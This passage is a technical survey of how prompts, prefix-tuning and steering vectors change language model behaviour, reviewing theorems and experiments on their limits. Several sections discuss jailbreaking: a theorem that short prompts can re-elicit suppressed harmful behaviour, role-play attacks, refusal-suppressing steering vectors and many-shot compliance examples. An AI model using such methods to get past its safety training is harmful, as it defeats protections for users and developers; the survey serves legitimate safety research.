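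In their simplest case, each task is a coin with its own probability of heads, and training draws that probability uniformly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the best prediction for heads is Laplace's rule,

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

Suppose a developer wants the model to behave like a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prefix of one head and seven tails sets the model's predicted probability of heads to $2/10 = 0.2$. But the model keeps updating its prediction on the flips that follow. If the next ten are all heads, its prediction rises to $12/20 = 0.6$, whereas a predictor fixed to the coin's true probability would stay at 0.2.

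Later evidence shifts the prediction less when the prefix is longer. After 199 heads and 799 tails the prediction is again 0.2, and the same ten heads raise it only to $210/1010 \approx 0.208$. But 1,000 heads in a row would still raise it to 0.6. The amount of contrary evidence needed to produce a given shift grows roughly in proportion to the length of the prefix, and no finite prefix can keep the prediction near 0.2 regardless of what follows.

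Ordinary testing would rarely reveal the short prefix's weakness. A coin with a 20% chance of heads lands heads ten times in a row about once in ten million attempts. A developer who tests on real flips of that coin will therefore almost never see the jump to 0.6, but someone who can choose the flips can cause it immediately.

Genewein and colleagues show that a long enough hard prompt can bring the ideal predictor arbitrarily close to any single task that had positive probability in training. If the target requires behaviour unlike that of any training task, no hard prompt will produce it. They concede that this second case is hard to recognise in a large language model, because nobody can list the tasks in its training data.

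### Why no series of flips specifies two coins

Now suppose the developer wants the model to predict flips as if the coin were equally likely to be either of two, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The ideal predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads. One head makes the second coin four times as likely as the first, so the prediction becomes $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Further heads move it closer to 0.8 but never above.

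The pretrained model begins in a similar way, at 0.5 and then 0.67, but after ten heads it reaches 0.92. A prefix cannot correct this. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the weight on each possible heads probability $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\theta^h (1-\theta)^t,$$

which has a single peak at $h/(h+t)$. The target needs two separate peaks with nothing between them. A prefix of mostly heads favours the second coin, and a prefix of mostly tails favours the first. A balanced prefix favours a fair coin, which is not part of the target at all. After three heads and three tails, the weight at 0.5 is 3.8 times the weight at 0.2 or 0.8, and more balanced flips only sharpen the peak.

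The result depends on the training mixture. If training had used only two coins, with heads probabilities of one third and two thirds, a balanced prefix would leave both equally likely. Evidence can also increase uncertainty about the task. If training used a fair coin 99% of the time and a coin that always lands tails 1% of the time, seven tails in a row would raise the probability of the second coin from 1% to about 56%, leaving the two coins almost equally likely. Genewein and colleagues note that such prompts are atypical, and that evidence narrows the range of tasks on average.

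If a predictor's training tasks include ones that read the prefix as a program and do what it specifies, a short prefix can make the predictor behave like any mixture of coins. An English sentence such as "this is one of two coins" works a little like such a program, so the coin result doesn't rule out a language model following it. The result does show that flips alone cannot convey that description to a model that has learned only to estimate a coin's bias. A universal predictor mixes over all computable ways of generating sequences. Suitable prompts exist for steering it to any computable target, but whether short ones suffice is an open problem.

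### Hard prompts, soft prompts and changed weights

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, which reads one item at a time and carries a memory forward. They pretrained both networks on sequences of 100 flips from random coins, adapted them to a target using sequences of 50, and tested them on sequences of 200. They scored each network by its extra loss compared with a predictor that knows which coin is in use.

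For the single coin with a heads probability of 0.2, none of the 64 possible hard prefixes of six flips was optimal. Six flips are too few because, under Laplace's rule, the ideal prediction is 0.125 after no heads and 0.25 after one, with no possible value in between. A soft prompt of six vectors, placed where the network's 128-number token vectors normally go, made both networks optimal over the 50 flips used in tuning, with only minor losses up to 200 flips. Two kinds of soft prefix that were more restricted, with vectors of only two numbers (one for each token in the vocabulary), did not reach the optimum.

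No kind of prefix reached the optimum on the two-coin mixture. Soft prompts improved on the unadapted model, but lengthening them to 25 vectors helped little. Training all the weights reached the optimum, as did low-rank adaptation (LoRA) of the transformer, which leaves the original weight matrices in place and adds to each a trainable matrix built from a few rows and columns. Both methods change the weights that determine how the network updates its estimate after each flip, which a prefix leaves unchanged.

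Treating a prompt as evidence doesn't explain everything soft prompts can do. On a transformer with random weights, which has learned no tasks to choose among, a soft prompt gave near-optimal predictions for both the two-coin mixture and random coins. Performance fell quickly beyond 50 flips, and the same method had little effect on an untrained LSTM. The optimised vectors exploit the network's particular circuitry, partly by driving it into activations that no hard prompt of the same length produces. The mathematical limits on the ideal predictor therefore don't strictly apply to soft prompts, and the failure on two coins is an experimental result for two small networks.

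### The bias that a prefix adds to attention

A related method, prefix-tuning, places learned vectors in front of the input at every layer instead of only the first. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks it above tuning the input vectors alone, which it ranks above choosing real tokens. Results improved with up to 200 vectors for summarising and up to ten for describing tables in words, then got slightly worse.

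Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, examined what such a prefix can do inside a single attention layer. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention that position $i$ gives to content position $j$, and let $t_i$ be the resulting output. If a prefix vector $s$ attracts a share $a_i$ of the attention at position $i$, the new attention weights and the new output are

$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = (1-a_i)\,t_i + a_i W_V s,$$

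where $W_V$ is the pretrained matrix that turns vectors into values. The formula follows from the softmax. The prefix adds one more term to the sum in the denominator, so every content token's share shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose a position gives three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. If a prefix takes half of that attention, the words keep 30%, 15% and 5%, so the first still gets twice as much as the second. If the output was $(4, 0)$ and the prefix's value is $(0, 8)$, the new output is $(2, 4)$. The content affects the size of the prefix's contribution, through the prefix's attention share $a_i$, but not its direction, $W_V s$. When $a_i$ is close to 1, the output retains little of the content.

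A longer prefix offers several directions, which the layer mixes according to how much attention each prefix vector receives. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the distribution of attention over the prefix hardly varied with the input, so the prefix used little of this extra flexibility. They suggest that each vector must both attract attention and supply a useful value, and that these requirements conflict.

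Petrov and colleagues tested whether the limit matters by training a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order. It reached 91% accuracy, with the head attending to the smallest digits first. Retraining all the weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy. Training a one-vector prefix instead, with the weights fixed, gave 0%, because the head still attended to the small digits first.

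A prefix worked well when the model had already learned the task. Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer model, with four heads, to sort digits in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add one to each digit or add two to each. The model had no indication of which task applied, so it got each one right only about a quarter of the time. A separate prefix for each task raised accuracy to between 90% and 98%. They propose that the attention layer computes all four answers at once and that the prefix's bias makes the following feed-forward layer select one.

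They then pretrained a 40-layer model on the same four tasks and trained a ten-vector prefix for each of two new ones. The first prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting the digits and then adding one, which combines two skills the model had already learned. The second reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires a new skill, counting. The counting task is not inherently hard, since a LoRA update to the feed-forward layers of a four-layer model reached 92% on it. A prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0% in that model.

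The success at sorting and adding counts against a narrow reading of the Bayesian account, because no training sequence came from that combined task. A prompt can sometimes produce a new behaviour by combining parts the model has already learned, so developers can't rely on a list of training tasks to know what prompts could make a model do.

### Does the limit hold in deep models?

The attention formula compares a layer with and without a prefix when the content vectors entering the layer are the same. This is true at the first layer. Later layers receive vectors that the prefix has already altered, and Petrov and colleagues work out what follows for the second layer, leaving out the feed-forward and residual parts for simplicity. Write $\mu = W_V s$ for the bias from the first layer and $H$ for the second layer's matching matrix. The score that decides how much position $i$ attends to position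 $j$ then includes the term

$$a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu^\top H\, t_j,$$

which depends on the content at $j$. The prefix can thus make the second layer pay more attention to content tokens with some feature. It cannot change $H$, which determines how a pair of content tokens match each other.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that something other than a failure to change attention limits how well prefixes work in large models. In their experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of deep models considerably but still performed badly. The direct evidence is thin, consisting of final-layer attention maps for one example from each of two datasets. The similarity between one layer's activations and those of the original model fell from 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors to 0.80 with 64, but this is only indirect evidence that attention changed.

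This finding is consistent with the formula, which already allowed a prefix to affect attention in later layers. But it counts against the stronger claim, made by Petrov and colleagues in the 2023 version of their paper, that prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". Genewein and colleagues quote a later version as saying that prefixes "may not be able to" learn such tasks.

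Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to a trade-off in the same equation, where the prefix and the content share a fixed total of attention. If every token received equal attention, a 32-vector prefix would get half of the total with a 32-token question, but only about 3% with a 1,000-token input. A strong prefix therefore leaves little attention for a short input, and a long input reduces the prefix's influence.

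Their alternative keeps the prefix from competing with the input for attention by adding a term $\phi(q_i)^\top M$ to the ordinary attention output, where $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $\phi$ is a fixed function and $M$ is a trained matrix. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one example per class and measured the following accuracy.

| Method | Emotions in comments | Topics of articles | Questions about dates |
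|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | 5.6% | 61.3% | 21.3% |
| LoRA | 36.2% | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| PrefixMemory-Tuning | 45.2% | 92.7% | 71.2% |

The large improvement over prefix-tuning doesn't prove that competition for attention was what limited prefix-tuning, because the new term also replaces a few directions with a full trained matrix, which can produce a much greater variety of adjustments. Testing each change separately would help distinguish the two explanations. The method also trains about 17 million numbers inside the attention layers, which makes it closer to changing the weights than to writing a prompt.

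### Universal models are specially built

Several theorems appear to show that prompts can make a fixed transformer do almost anything. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) considers functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another, where the output doesn't change too abruptly as the input changes. It proves that, for any error tolerance, a single transformer can approximate every such function, given the right soft prompt for each.

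The construction rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. The designers choose the transformer's weights so that it computes whichever of these functions the prompt specifies. For example, if each sequence has two numbers, each rounded to one of ten values, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so there are $100^{100} = 10^{200}$ functions. A prompt that can specify any of them needs at least 200 entries with ten possible values each, as many as it would take to list the output for every input.

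Petrov and colleagues build a smaller example in which one vector is a complete lookup table of replies to every possible one-token question. Their attention formula still holds, but the network never needs new attention patterns because it was built to retrieve entries from its prompt. The weights of a model trained on ordinary text won't necessarily work this way.

The theorems differ in what they hold fixed. A universality theorem establishes that some model exists for which a suitable prompt always exists. A developer needs to know what prompts can do with a particular model's weights, which can be very little. If a feed-forward layer multiplied everything by zero and nothing bypassed it, no prefix could restore the lost information. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also construct simple datasets that a given one-layer transformer cannot reproduce exactly with a soft prompt of any length.

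In practice, too, soft prompts can produce more distinct outputs than ordinary tokens can. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B, a language model, with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, they got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences in a search that was not exhaustive. This is still a tiny share of the roughly $10^{45}$ sequences of that length.

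### Hard prompts are hard to find

Even when a good hard prompt exists, someone has to find it. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a task as a finite list of questions with their correct answers, and look for a single prompt to put before every question. The model's weights stay fixed, and the prompt's length is at most $c\,n^d$, where $n$ is the length of the longest answer and $c$ and $d$ are constants. A prompt succeeds if the average loss on the answers is below a chosen limit.

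Deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, even with one question and one answer. Finding the best prompt is therefore NP-hard. No known method solves every problem of this kind in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a transformer for which finding such a prompt means solving the puzzle.

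The theorem covers the worst case and treats the transformer as part of the problem's input, so prompts may be easy to find for some models. It also concerns exact solutions, while users are often content with a good prompt. But it matters as much for preventing an output as for producing one. Certifying that no prompt up to some length makes a model give a particular answer with a particular probability requires answering the same question in the negative, and no efficient general method is known for that either.

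Yu and colleagues also ask how many examples a developer needs before a prompt's success on them predicts its success on new ones. In their bound, this number grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and prompts of up to 20 tokens, it takes about 176,000 examples to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no prompt's measured success rate differs from its true rate by more than ten percentage points. For a single prompt chosen before anyone looked at the test examples, a standard inequality gives the same assurance with 185. A developer who tries many prompts and reports the best one's score on the same examples therefore has much weaker evidence than one who gets the same score with a prompt chosen in advance.

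### Short prompts and long answers

Yu and colleagues prove two results about prompts that are much shorter than the answer, meaning that $d$ is less than 1. One holds for every model and follows from counting. There are about $10^{45}$ prompts of ten tokens and $10^{90}$ answers of 20 tokens. Each prompt can give at most one answer a probability above one half, so for any given question, ten-token prompts can make at most a tiny fraction of the answers that likely.

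The other result is that, for a fixed transformer and long enough answers, a short prompt barely changes the average loss per token. The prompt can strongly affect the first tokens, but its effect on the output scores shrinks as the answer grows. Yu and colleagues conclude that short prompts do little to help a model with long tasks that it couldn't otherwise solve.

That conclusion can mislead, because the loss at each token is measured assuming that the answer so far is correct. Suppose a model would reply in French 1% of the time, and the prompt "Answer in French" raises this to nearly 100%. Once the first French words are in place, the model continues in French with or without the prompt. The prompt therefore reduces the loss by about 4.6 nats at the start and almost nothing later, an average of less than 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. This is a tiny effect by the theorem's measure,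 even though the prompt determines the language of the whole reply. The theorem is more informative about answers for which the model needs the prompt throughout, such as a long text in a code that it cannot pick up from the text itself.

### Very long prompts and ignored questions

A prompt can also be so long that it outweighs the difference between two questions. Yu and colleagues consider two questions of the same length that end in the same token, and an answer longer than either. They prove that, for any transformer, a prompt above a certain length that produces this answer to one question will produce it almost as readily for the other. This threshold grows faster than the length of the answer.

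If ten such questions have ten different answers, the average loss can't fall much below $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, the loss of a model that gives each answer a probability of 10% regardless of the question.

The theorem gives no threshold for any actual model, so a developer can't use it to judge whether 10,000 tokens of instructions are too many. The threshold also depends on how strongly the model favours some tokens over others. If 20 question tokens follow a 10,000-token prompt and all attention scores are equal, the question tokens receive 0.2% of the attention. If training has raised their scores by 5, each counts $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much, and together they receive about 23%. This is consistent with the theorem, because a much longer prompt would still reduce their share to almost nothing.

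Yu and colleagues show that both problems are avoidable with prompts whose length stays in proportion to the answer's, but only by giving examples of particular transformers that avoid them. They also prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers within a fixed loss limit using prompts of polynomial length. This result is compatible with the universality theorems, which use soft prompts or purpose-built transformers. Yu and colleagues also have a positive result for cases where the answers' length is limited and the transformer's designer knows the questions in advance.

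### Behaviours that retain some probability

The Bayesian account has an uncomfortable consequence for models trained to avoid certain behaviour. If the training made the behaviour rare but did not remove it, enough evidence could in principle make it likely again. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) turned this into a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write the model's distribution over text as

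$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ makes up the rest and $\alpha$ is greater than zero. The theorem says that some prompt exists after which the whole model behaves almost as badly as $P_-$. The length it needs grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

Suppose the bad component has a weight $\alpha$ of one in a million, and each sentence of suitable text raises its log-odds by 0.5 nats on average. Reaching even odds takes $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$ nats, or about 28 sentences. Further training that cut $\alpha$ by another factor of a thousand would add only about 14 sentences.

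The theorem requires more than a positive $\alpha$. The component $P_-$ must keep behaving badly after a prompt, and its text must remain distinguishable from that of $P_+$ by at least some minimum amount per sentence, so that evidence accumulates. The prompt must also fit in the model's context window. Softmax gives every sentence a positive probability, but this alone doesn't satisfy the assumptions. For example, a model might produce an abusive sentence once in a million, whatever came before, and then return to normal. Such a model would have no persistent abusive component for a prompt to select. Training on calm replies to insults pushes a model in this direction, although the tagging experiments by Korbak and colleagues did not produce a model that withstood repeated attacks.

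Wolf and colleagues prove that such a prompt exists under these assumptions, but not that an attacker can find it. The result by Yu and colleagues means that no known efficient search works for every model. This offers little protection in any particular case, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and it need not be the shortest. Petrov and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot supply a skill the model lacks, so they read the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that current training hides unwanted skills instead of removing them.

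## How steering vectors work

A prefix influences an attention layer only to the extent that the layer attends to it. An engineer can avoid this dependence by adding a steering vector directly to the residual stream while the model runs. This requires access to the model's activations, but no retraining or extra text.

### From paired examples to a vector

A common way to find such a vector is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues published in 2024. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, follow a typical version of the procedure. For a trait such as politeness, they build 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for a lot of the trait and the other for little. They run every prompt through the model and record the activations $h$ at one middle layer, such as layer 16 of 32. The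 steering vector is the average difference,

$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right].$$

During generation, the program multiplies the steering vector $v$ by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the activations $h$ at that layer, giving $h + \alpha v$. It usually does this at every token position. A positive strength should produce more of the trait and a negative one less.

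Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair. If three pairs give the differences $(2, 1)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(2, 0)$, the average is $(2, 0)$, so the second feature cancels out. But anything that always accompanies the trait remains. If the polite prompts are all longer than the rude ones, $v$ also contains whatever the model computes about length.

The method assumes that a trait corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that moving further along it expresses the trait more strongly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) traces this idea to word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a single word. Researchers found that adding and subtracting these lists could reproduce relations between words. Later work reported directions inside language models for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal.

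### The same shift on two inputs

In the simplest case, the log-odds of a behaviour depend linearly on the activations at the steered layer:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot h + b.$$

Steering then adds $\alpha\, w \cdot v$ to the log-odds for every input. If $w \cdot v = 0.5$ and the strength $\alpha$ is 4, the shift is 2. An input with log-odds of −1 moves to 1, which raises the probability of the behaviour from 27% to 73%. An input at −5 moves to −3, which raises the probability only from 0.7% to 4.7%. In both cases the odds grow by the same factor, $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

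A test set with equal numbers of both inputs would show an average rise from 14% to 39%, which matches neither input. The effect is also uneven when the engineer reverses the vector to suppress a behaviour. A log-odds shift of −2 takes one input from 73% to 27%, but an input that starts at 99.3% only falls to 95.3%. So even when the linear assumption holds exactly, a fixed vector can keep the behaviour below a chosen probability on every input only if something else limits how high the log-odds can start.

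### What later layers do to the shift

A real model has many layers between the steered one and the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath approximate the change in the output scores as

$$\alpha\, J(x)\, v,$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ lists how strongly each output score responds to a small change in each activation. It depends on the input $x$, because a nonlinear layer responds differently at different activations. The same vector can therefore have a large effect on one input and a small or opposite effect on another.

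With just two ReLUs, the same steering vector can raise an output, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the input. Suppose later layers turn a feature $h$ into the log-odds $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h-2)$, and the steering vector adds 2 to the feature. If the feature starts at 0, the log-odds rise from 0 to 2. If it starts at 2, they fall from 2 to 0. If it starts at −5, they stay at 0, because both ReLUs still output 0. Braun notes that steering a real model can also have no effect or the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, even when it works on average.

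Large strengths cause a further problem because later layers normalise their input. Suppose the activations have length 10 and are perpendicular to a steering vector of length 1. With a strength of 10, rescaling the sum to length 10 shrinks the original activations to 71% of their size. With a strength of 100, it shrinks them to about 10%, so later layers receive only a weak signal from the text.

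### Setting a limit instead of pushing

A fixed vector pushes every activation equally, including those that need no correction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead set a minimum value for activations along one direction, which separates a chat model's usual helpful-assistant character from the other characters it can play. To find this direction, they had three models answer 240 questions both normally and in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester or ghost. They then subtracted the mean activation of the role-playing answers from that of the normal ones.

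The first experiments used ordinary steering along this axis. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt another identity, sometimes with an invented birthplace and career. Pushing them towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to these prompts between 65% and 89% of the time.

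Models also moved along the axis without any attack. They stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding, but drifted away from it when simulated users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The drift called for a method that would correct these conversations and leave the coding ones alone. Lu and colleagues call theirs activation capping. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a floor $\tau$, it computes

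$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection, which measures how far the activation lies along $v$. With a floor of 4, a projection of 1 rises to 4 and a projection of 6 stays where it is. Adding a fixed $3v$ would also bring the first to 4, but it would push the second to 9.

Capping also works better on extreme inputs, because it raises the projection to the floor however far the text has lowered it, while a fixed shift may be too small. But the floor constrains only one number at one layer, as a scale of zero does in a FiLM layer. Later layers can lower the projection again, and Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

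The capped number is also only loosely related to harm. Activations for the roles "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant's, but the demon role led to more harmful replies.

Lu and colleagues tested various floors and ranges of layers using 1,100 role-play attacks and four capability tests. The best setting put the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in a large set of sample answers. It capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of capability on these tests. If the attacks succeed 65% to 89% of the time without capping, a 60% reduction leaves a success rate of 26% to 35%. The setting may work less well against new attacks, because the researchers chose it using the same tests that produced these figures.

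The right floor depends on the inputs. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines the same layers of Qwen 3 32B and finds that floors chosen on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a language's ordinary replies have projections below the English floor, capping alters those replies unnecessarily. If the projections are far above that floor, a conversation can drift a long way before capping takes effect.

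Lu and colleagues describe capping as a form of conditional steering, since it acts only when the projection is too low. A limit can also work from above. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, remove a concept by subtracting its direction $w$ only where the projection is positive:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w)}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

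With $w = (1, 0)$, the activation $(3, 5)$ becomes $(0, 5)$, while $(-3, 5)$ stays the same.

The condition can also come from a separate classifier. A program could add a refusal vector only when the classifier recognises a dangerous request, which would spare harmless requests from side effects. But the classifier limits the guarantee, because any dangerous request it misses reaches the model without steering.

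### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the same task, working a given concept into the reply to an unrelated instruction. For example, the model might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge while answering a question about cooking. The study used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and steered each at two layers, with 500 concepts per layer.

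A language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall, so a method gains nothing by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question. For each steering vector, the researchers tried 14 strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five others.

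| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text before the instruction | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through small trained matrices | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Weights, through small trained matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along the averaged difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along a feature learned without labels | 0.165 |
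| Linear probe | Activations, along the direction that best detects the concept | 0.098 |

The difference-in-means method uses the same subtraction as contrastive activation addition but does not match the examples in pairs. It scored about a quarter as high as prompting. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature supplies a candidate steering direction.

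The linear probe detected concepts as well as any method did. Given one passage with the concept and one without, it ranked the right one higher about 94% of the time. But adding its direction to the activations did very little to make the model write about the concept. A direction can indicate that a concept is present even if later layers don't use that direction to produce text about it.

Increasing the steering strength did not make steering match prompting. Each increase lowered the instruction-following score for every steering method, which is consistent with a large vector outweighing the influence of the text. The test was limited to replies of at most 128 tokens and to concepts taken from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, which tend to concern particular words more than broad traits such as honesty.

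Researchers have since raised the scores by training the vectors. In a method called RePS, Wu, Yu and colleagues train a vector so that adding it makes a reply with the concept more likely than an ordinary reply, and removing its direction makes the ordinary reply more likely. RePS beat prompting in one of six settings.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) also train the steering strength, so nobody has to search for it afterwards. They start with small vector entries and a large strength. In a model with 2,500 features, entries of about 0.02 and a strength of about 50 give a product of about 1 per feature. Their best version, PrOSV, adds the vector only at a few prompt tokens, such as the first two and last two. The model attends to these altered positions as it generates the reply, so the vector still affects the output.

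| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| RePS, vector at every token | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| PrOSV, vector at a few prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Steering now does best on two of these three models, each steered at a single layer, though the Qwen result covers only 100 concepts and the margin is small. The instructions were also short, averaging 13 to 21 tokens in a smaller set of the same kind. On arithmetic problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, prompting did best on all three models, and steering a few tokens reduced accuracy much less than steering all of them.

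Steering with autoencoders can also improve without better training. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use labelled examples to select and label autoencoder features, and come close to the score LoRA reached in *AxBench*. The low score for autoencoders was therefore partly due to the choice of features and their poor descriptions.

### Many vectors with nearly the same effect

A vector for "honesty" can make a model's answers more honest without being how the model represents honesty. In the linear case, the log-odds change by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$, so any two vectors with the same $w \cdot v$ have the same effect on the behaviour. If $w = (1, 0, 0)$, then $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(2, 5, -7)$ work equally well. In a model with 4,096 features, there are 4,095 independent directions that could be added to the vector without changing the log-odds.

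Venkatesh and Kurapath make a stronger claim, about all of the model's output scores together. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ give the same outputs, as does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$. The proof assumes that the layers are differentiable, that steering can affect the output at all, and that the effect grows in proportion to the strength. It also needs a $v_0$ that the later layers ignore.

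This last requirement is harder to meet than the proof suggests. The Jacobian varies with the input, but the same $v_0$ must have no effect for any prompt. If only direction $a$ has no effect for one prompt and only direction $b$ has none for another, no such vector exists. A vocabulary is also much larger than the number of features, so there may be no direction with exactly zero effect, even for a single prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have very little effect. As evidence, they show that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B. But how much activations vary along a direction doesn't show how much that direction affects later layers, and with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation.

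The main experiment tests five traits on two models, comparing each steering vector with a version that has a random direction added at right angles to it. Classifiers score the trait in the replies to 100 prompts. The gap between the two versions averaged about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen 2.5 3B, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. The random directions had length 1, so this is a demanding test only if the steering vector isn't much longer.

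They also compared the averaged difference with a vector from another method, the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that both vectors work, or that neither affects the score much.

The outputs differed substantially. When the added direction was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token scores by 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this change was smaller than the difference between steering with $v$ and steering with an unrelated random vector, with a ratio of about 0.7 for Qwen. But replacing $v$ with a random vector removes one change and introduces another. If the two changes are equally large and at right angles, the ratio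 is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ even when later layers respond to both. In a further test, the gap in trait scores reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

A steering vector's success shows that it influences a trait, but not that the model represents the trait along that vector's direction. Vectors that point in different directions can change a trait by similar amounts while differing in their other effects. Using another model, Llama 2 7B, Braun found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well overall.

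### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue against treating successful steering as evidence of what a model would do if somebody found the right prompt, as researchers sometimes do. A model can receive only finitely many prompts, so without steering its layers can produce only finitely many activations, which are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these activations almost surely produces one that no prompt could.

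"Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights. The proof considers the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt. This distance is a type of smooth function of the weights that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues complete the proof by constructing one setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero.

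The argument assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, starting weights drawn from an ordinary continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps. It relies on a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely give different activations, before and after training. Mishra and colleagues prove their result for random steering vectors and for averaged differences with at least two prompts on each side. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's activation at one position, but the activation at the next position would then almost surely differ.

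Researchers tested three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, using one vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" character, with ten prompts for each. They used an inversion algorithm to look for a prompt that reproduces a given activation. The algorithm tries every vocabulary token in the first position until one matches, then moves on to the next position. It recovered every prompt exactly from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. When it was made to take the closest token instead, it mostly returned the original prompt, which produced unsteered replies.

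This algorithm is limited to prompts of the same length as the original, so they also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new request and measured how close the activations came to the steered ones. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

That experiment also shows the limit of the theorem, which concerns exact matches between activations, not the resulting text. A prompt and a vector can both stop a model from refusing while producing different activations. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between the activations, so a prompt might come within a thousandth of a steered activation and lead to the same reply. Mishra and colleagues leave that possibility for future work. The proof doesn't cover models that store their numbers in a reduced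 set of values, where exact matches are easier to get, although an experiment with one such model gave similar results.

Mishra and colleagues also discuss an account that treats steering and worked examples as two forms of Bayesian updating. In this account, steering changes the prior odds of a concept, and examples add evidence for it. They object that steering and examples lead to different internal states, but different activations can still give the same odds. For example, a vector that adds 2 to the log-odds of a behaviour multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and so does a set of examples that adds 2. The account could therefore hold for a model's predictions even if no prompt reproduces a steered activation.

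Safety testers therefore need to test each kind of access separately. If a vector makes a model comply with harmful requests, anyone who can run the model on their own machine can exploit it, but users who can only write text may have no equivalent prompt. The theorem doesn't rule out that a different prompt may work just as well.

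## Where steering vectors fail

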